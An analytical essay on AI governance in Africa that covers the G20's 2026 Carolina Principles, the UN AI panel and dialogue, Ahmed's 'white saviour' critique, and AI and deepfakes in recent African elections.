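Before a meeting of technology and trade ministers in North Carolina that September, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new bodies to govern AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety. The ministers agreed on the "Carolina Principles", which favour investment in research, faster commercialisation and the use of existing regulators, with new rules only for problems that existing rules cannot handle. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that all G20 members backed the principles, though this can only refer to the members that attended.

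The G20 ministers (2026) call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. Gökkoyun (2026) reports in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said adopting the principles did not mean harmonising laws or regulators. Ahmed and colleagues had also recommended flexible regulation and would probably welcome the support for it. But they wanted it within a coordinated system, whereas under the G20 principles each government writes its own rules.

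Two other passages matter for African governments. The ministers want to remove "unnecessary data localization mandates" but do not define "unnecessary", so a narrow rule on electoral records might survive. They also list compulsory technology transfer among the trade barriers they want to address. The brief had asked the G20 to promote technology transfer, but after this statement any transfer would depend on companies' goodwill. The ministers did support helping developing countries run their intellectual property systems and promised voluntary cooperation on skills. Their statement mentions neither Africa nor the United Nations.

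| Recommendation of the 2023 brief | Position in early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating committee | A task force in 2025, but no permanent body | Not taken up |
| Seats for regional organisations | The African Union joined the G20 itself; ASEAN and Mercosur have no seats | Partly met |
| Global South Working Group | Absent from the 2025 and 2026 statements on AI | Not taken up |
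| Global AI Knowledge Hub | A UNESCO facility shares policy experience, but there is no central hub | Partly met |
| Coordinated rules and finance | Voluntary funding for Africa; each country keeps its own rules | Partly met on finance only |
| Work with other organisations | UN bodies and the OECD contributed in 2025; no commitment to technology transfer | Partly met |

G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The United States has left South Africa off the guest list and added Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reports that South Africa is already talking to the United Kingdom, which will host the G20 in 2027. A British presidency could revive some of the African agenda, but the Institute for Security Studies warns that a quiet year may lower what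 other members expect to do for Africa. A permanent committee might have kept the work going between presidencies if it could meet without the host's approval.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

While the G20's interest in AI and development rose and fell, the United Nations set up two bodies on AI. Member states agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, which also led to the working group on data governance, and the General Assembly established them in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and assess the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. The other is an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state.

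Together, the panel and the dialogue provide some of what Ahmed and colleagues wanted from the G20. The panel could give small governments independent expertise, and the dialogue gives African countries a seat without an invitation from a G20 host. But neither body can make rules, and a seat is of limited use to a ministry that cannot spare staff to prepare for the meetings. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a roadmap to set the dialogue's priorities and make the process more predictable.

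Some governments and organisations would rather have the UN lead. The South Centre told the G20 task force's meeting in September 2025 that the UN should remain central to AI governance, though it praised South Africa's work. At the 2026 ministerial meeting, China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Ahmed and colleagues expected the G20 and the UN to work together but did not say which should prevail if the two disagreed.

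## The criticism of "white saviour" thinking and the case of African elections

The 2023 brief proposed more seats for poorer countries, but this may change little if rich countries still supply the ideas and choose whom to listen to. In *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance*, an August 2024 essay for the European University Institute, Ahmed compares the export of Western AI rules to charity that ignores what its recipients know and want. Two months earlier, she co-wrote an article on AI in African elections, which provides a practical case for testing the essay's broad claims.

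### From charity campaigns to AI rules

The phrase comes from the Nigerian-American novelist Teju Cole. In March 2012 the American charity Invisible Children released *Kony 2012*, a hugely popular video that urged viewers to help stop the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony. Cole responded with a series of tweets. In one, he called the "White Savior Industrial Complex" the fastest-growing industry in the United States, according to Opinio Juris' *Should We Resist the “White Savior Industrial Complex”?* (2012). In another, quoted in Flavorwire's *Teju Cole on Kony 2012 and the White Savior Industrial Complex*, he said the white saviour "supports brutal policies in the morning, founds charities in the afternoon". Cole objected that such campaigns meet the rescuers' emotional needs without addressing the causes of the suffering.

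In Ahmed's version, the rescuers are Western experts, governments and donors who offer their own AI rules as "golden standards" for everyone. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People build their own values and biases into AI systems.
2. Most of the people who make these systems, study their ethics and write rules for them are in the Global North.
3. Their rules often suit other countries badly, and countries that copy them go on relying on foreign expertise.
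4. AI governance therefore repeats the inequalities of colonialism.

She concludes that people from the Global Majority should have a much larger part in writing the rules.

Her examples are mostly general, and she does not name a country that an imported AI rule has harmed. She says EU regulations may not suit countries with other institutions and priorities, and Western privacy laws may not reflect attitudes to privacy elsewhere. She also says Western technology companies keep the stable, well-paid AI jobs at home and send insecure, low-paid work abroad.

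South Africa is Ahmed's most detailed case. She writes that well-funded members of a privileged minority present themselves abroad as the "voices of African people" and have little reason to challenge arrangements that benefit them. The World Bank passage she quotes on the country's digital divide supports her point about inequality but not her claims about motives. She names no person, organisation or grant, so readers cannot check those claims. She also runs a think tank in the same field, so she is a participant in the dispute she describes.

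Her remedies are better representation, solutions designed for local conditions, funding for partnerships, research that values local knowledge, and "ethical pluralism", by which she means global rules that leave room for different ethical traditions. For example, one society might treat consent to share medical records as the patient's choice alone, while another expects the family to take part. She does not say what should happen when a tradition conflicts with someone's rights, such as when a family wants to overrule an adult patient.

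### How well the evidence supports the argument

There is good evidence that AI systems carry values and biases. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found ChatGPT mostly mirrored American values. It also cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 test of commercial facial analysis software, which found error rates of 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women. But a system can pick up a bias from its training data even if none of its makers hold it. Hiring more African engineers would therefore help only if it also led to different data and better tests.

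A few regions also clearly dominate AI. Png (2022) reports in *At the Tensions of South and North* that Europe and North America account for 58 per cent of the world's AI policy and governance frameworks, and Africa for 1.4 per cent. Several African governments have since published AI strategies, but these have not closed the gap in computing power or money. But "Global North" is a poor name for the dominant group because it leaves out China. Png points out that Chinese companies and standards bodies make it harder to separate North from South, and Ahmed's 2023 brief counted China among the "AI Big Three".

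The claim that current rules repeat colonial inequalities is partly a matter of interpretation. Some governments do copy foreign laws. In *Strategy as Governance*, Yilma and Wodajo (2025) describe a draft Ethiopian law that largely follows the EU's AI Act. It bans certain uses of AI and sets rules for systems according to their risk. But Ethiopian officials chose this model, and adapting an existing law takes less work than writing a new one. Yilma and Wodajo also found that no African country had passed an AI law, so there was little evidence on whether copied laws do harm.

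The trade in African data and cheap labour resembles the old trade in raw materials, and colonial history may explain why African countries began with less money and infrastructure. But the advantages of scale described earlier would favour large foreign companies even if there had been no colonialism. Ahmed does not compare former colonies with similarly poor countries that largely escaped colonial rule, which could help separate the two explanations.

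Neglect may also do more damage than unwanted help. *White Noise*, a response to the Kony campaign by a former Human Rights Watch worker, argues that Western indifference is a bigger worry than missionary zeal, citing the failure to stop the Rwandan genocide. In a similar case involving AI, Segun and colleagues report that Meta's content moderation missed hate speech and violent posts during the war in Tigray, Ethiopia. Ethiopians needed more attention from a foreign company, which rules against imposing Western standards would not have provided.

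Better representation might not be enough either. Png describes a "paradox of participation", in which organisations include people from poorer countries but keep control of the money, the agenda and the decisions. This supports Ahmed's suspicion of token representation but weakens her first remedy, because an African expert invited onto a panel also needs a vote or a budget.

### AI in African elections

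Ahmed and Maru (2024) wrote *AI can make African elections more efficient, but trust must be built* for The Conversation, a website where academics address the general public. They think AI's effect on African elections depends on whether people trust AI and whether states can regulate its use by everyone, including the ruling party. They give examples from five countries.

| Country | Benefits they report | Risks they report |
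|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The Umati project scanned social media for hate speech | The consultancy Cambridge Analytica allegedly used AI to target voters with disinformation in 2017; critics faulted data protection in the national ID system |
| South Africa | Bots helped to limit disinformation in 2024 | Anonymous influencers spread polarising content, often automatically |
| Nigeria | Fingerprint matching found duplicate registrations in 2019 | Critics accused telecoms companies of weak data protection and surveillance |
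| Ghana | Facial recognition verified voters in 2020 | None given |
| Sierra Leone | A monitoring platform identified hate speech and incitement | None given |

Some of the details are unreliable. They date Sierra Leone's general election to 2021, but the country voted in 2018 and 2023. They date Umati to 2022, although it began before Kenya's 2013 election. For Ghana, they link to a press release from Neurotechnology, a company that sells biometric software. They give no error rates for any of the systems. In an electorate of ten million, if face scanners failed to recognise 1 per cent of voters, 100,000 people could be unable to vote unless officials had another way to identify them.

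Ahmed and Maru want clear rules against using AI to manipulate elections or suppress the opposition, with penalties for offenders and remedies for victims. They also recommend public education and more AI systems built in Africa for local needs. They suggest starting from the guidelines on digital and social media from the Association of African Electoral Authorities. They want rules to promote African cultural values "that protect human rights". This condition excludes traditions that violate rights, which limits the pluralism of the later essay.

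### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Later elections confirmed their warnings about disinformation, although much of it did not need AI. *The Evolving Role of Deepfakes in Shaping Gendered Disinformation* (Nyamwire and Iyer, 2026) draws on monitoring by local organisations in Uganda, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Tanzania. A deepfake is synthetic video, audio or imagery that convincingly imitates a real person. In Uganda, a student pleaded guilty to sharing a TikTok clip in which an AI-generated imitation of the Speaker of Parliament's voice criticised the president. Another video put the face of a young woman running for parliament onto someone else's body, and some critics then accused her of leaking it herself.

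In Tanzania, someone added AI-generated speech to real footage of President Samia Suluhu Hassan at the United Nations, so that she seemed to offer her daughter to a Kenyan journalist. But two other clips that supposedly showed unrest in Tanzania were real videos from Kenya and Nepal with false captions. In Côte d'Ivoire, people reused old pictures and copied false claims from one Facebook account to another. A law that covered only AI-generated content would not apply to the falsely captioned videos or the Ivorian posts.

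Nyamwire and Iyer found more deepfakes of women than of men in politics, but they acknowledge lacking systematic data for a comparison. They also did not measure how many votes the deepfakes changed. The harm to candidates is easier to see. In Cameroon, one woman left the presidential race to escape online abuse, though Nyamwire and Iyer do not say that deepfakes were part of it.

None of the four countries had a law on AI in political campaigns, such as a requirement to label AI-generated material. Election officials elsewhere had the same problem. International IDEA's *Report of the Regional Roundtable, Artificial Intelligence in Electoral Processes* (2026) covers a December 2025 meeting of election commissions from southern Africa and nearby island states. Participants hoped to use AI to clean voter rolls, answer voters' questions and detect cyberattacks, but worried that reliance on outside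 suppliers would weaken their independence. They urged governments to pass laws on AI in elections and urged commissions to train their own staff. Ahmed and Maru had identified the same gaps in law and skills 18 months earlier.

Ahmed and Maru pay less attention to whether governments want fair elections. In 2025 Malawi and Seychelles held competitive and peaceful elections, which the Institute for Security Studies attributes to working national institutions, independent courts and political norms. The governments of Tanzania and Cameroon clamped down on their opponents. Better AI regulators would not have prevented the repression, and a government that represses its opponents could use new powers over online content against them.

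Zambia's August 2026 election also shows the limits of focusing on AI. Whitehead (2026), in *Zambia Police Warn Against AI-Generated Misinformation Targeting Officials Ahead of 2026 Elections*, reported a police warning in June about misleading AI-generated content. But when the electoral commission suspended the count the day after the vote, it cited attacks on polling officials and the theft of ballot papers, according to the Associated Press' *Zambia suspends vote counting in election over reports of violence* (2026). The press freedom group MISA (2026) welcomed Zambia's new access to information law but called it a "paper" victory because institutions had stayed silent.

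AI may still make such tensions worse. Benabid (2026), in *Disinformation in the Age of "AI" in Africa*, describes synthetic disinformation as a multiplier of existing political and social divisions. Before South Africa's 2026 municipal elections, a researcher quoted in Mzekandaba's *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts* (2026) warned that low-cost tools let malicious actors deceive large numbers of people.

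### Whether the Global South has common interests

Ahmed often treats the Global South, or the Global Majority, as a group that wants the same things from AI governance. Hogan and Patrick (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Global South*, quote critics who say the label ignores the differences between countries. Income per head in Burundi is $259, less than 4 per cent of Colombia's. India and China compete to lead the group, and some analysts speak of a "South of the global South", the small, poor states that larger ones dominate. In AI, China sells data centres and cloud services to African countries, so the two sides have opposing interests in prices and control of data.

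Hogan and Patrick defend the term as a political label for countries that see themselves as shut out of power. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted on a call for a new international economic order. The United States, Europe and their allies opposed it, Türkiye abstained, and the rest of the world supported it.

This is a good answer when countries want more votes or seats, because they can agree on that even if they differ on much else. It is less convincing for detailed AI rules, which Chinese suppliers and African customers would have to bargain over. Ahmed recognises in her South African example that a privileged group can claim to speak for everyone, and the same can happen between countries.

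### Whether African countries should wait to regulate AI

In *Why Hasty AI Regulation Could Hurt Africa*, Gitau and Kitonga (2024) argue that Africa's AI industry is too young for strict rules. African developers lack local data, affordable computing power, trained staff and paying customers. Gitau and Kitonga want governments to work on these shortages first and think existing privacy and data protection laws are enough for now. Gitau runs a digital innovation company, so she stands to benefit from light regulation, but small firms do find it harder than large ones to pay for lawyers and audits.

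Yilma and Wodajo also base an argument on Ethiopia, where they report that the state's AI institute develops and sells AI products and can also regulate private AI research and development. A private firm's regulator may therefore be its competitor. The draft law would define the institute's regulatory powers further and add criminal penalties.

African governments, however, have been slow to regulate AI. Most of their AI policies are strategies, which set goals but do not bind companies. According to Yilma and Wodajo, even the African Union's 2024 AI strategy served mainly to give African states a common position in negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact. They warn that without stronger follow-up, Africans would have to settle for less than people in other regions.

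Data protection laws may help a voter whose records a company misuses, but they were not written to make a campaign label a synthetic video. Governments could regulate such uses of AI in campaigns without putting the same burden on a start-up that helps farmers identify crop diseases. Ahmed would probably accept this, since she, Gitau and Kitonga all object to rules that ignore local conditions.

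### Whether blaming outsiders excuses African governments

Hogan and Patrick also report the criticism that leaders can use grievances against the North to hide their own failures. African governments do misuse technology. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police claimed to have caught more than 836 suspects with the help of facial recognition cameras. Activists feared the cameras because of the government's human rights record. Nigeria's government asked Twitter for access that would let it delete users' posts. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* lists Rwanda's government and a Sudanese paramilitary force among the early users of deepfakes and AI-powered propaganda.

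Ahmed's 2024 essay barely mentions such abuses, but the elections article covers them more fully. Ahmed and Maru criticise Kenya's ID system and want oversight of ruling parties and protection for the opposition. Foreign companies and African governments can share the blame, as when the Chinese company Huawei supplied Uganda's cameras.

The criticism still applies to some of her remedies. If African states gain more control over AI systems, as Ahmed and Maru recommend, citizens will need courts and regulators that can stop the state from abusing that control. Ethical pluralism carries a similar risk, because a government could defend censorship as respect for local values. The best safeguard she offers is the elections article's condition that those values must protect human rights.

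### An African agenda for AI safety

Segun and colleagues share many of Ahmed's concerns, including dependence on foreign technology, the lack of African voices in global debates and AI systems that ignore local conditions. They also use the language of "digital colonialism". But they start from the harms that AI might do, while Ahmed's essay starts from who has the authority to speak. They list many more harms than she does, including terrorist propaganda, military drones, fraud, job losses and electronic waste.

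They call the International AI Safety Report the gold standard in the field, and Ahmed uses nearly the same phrase as a criticism. They take their categories of risk from the report and fill them with African cases, which shows that African researchers can adapt an international framework without accepting all of its priorities.

They want policy based on human rights, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system for disinformation and deepfakes, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security. The warning system would come with tests in at least 25 African languages. This would help because Nyamwire and Iyer found that automated moderation struggled with local languages in the recent elections.

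The human rights principle also gives African citizens a clearer claim against their own governments than ethical pluralism does. Ahmed gives more attention to inequality among Africans. Her question about who gets to represent the poor majority would apply to the new institute's staff and the forum's delegates.

Carrying out the plan would be difficult. Of 41 African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose data end in 2023, only 11 showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Segun and colleagues want the institute to test the most advanced models but acknowledge that African researchers lack the computing power to do this well. Like the 2023 G20 brief, their paper does not include a cost estimate or a source of funding. If foreign governments or technology companies funded the institute, it might depend on the outsiders whose influence it was meant to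 reduce.
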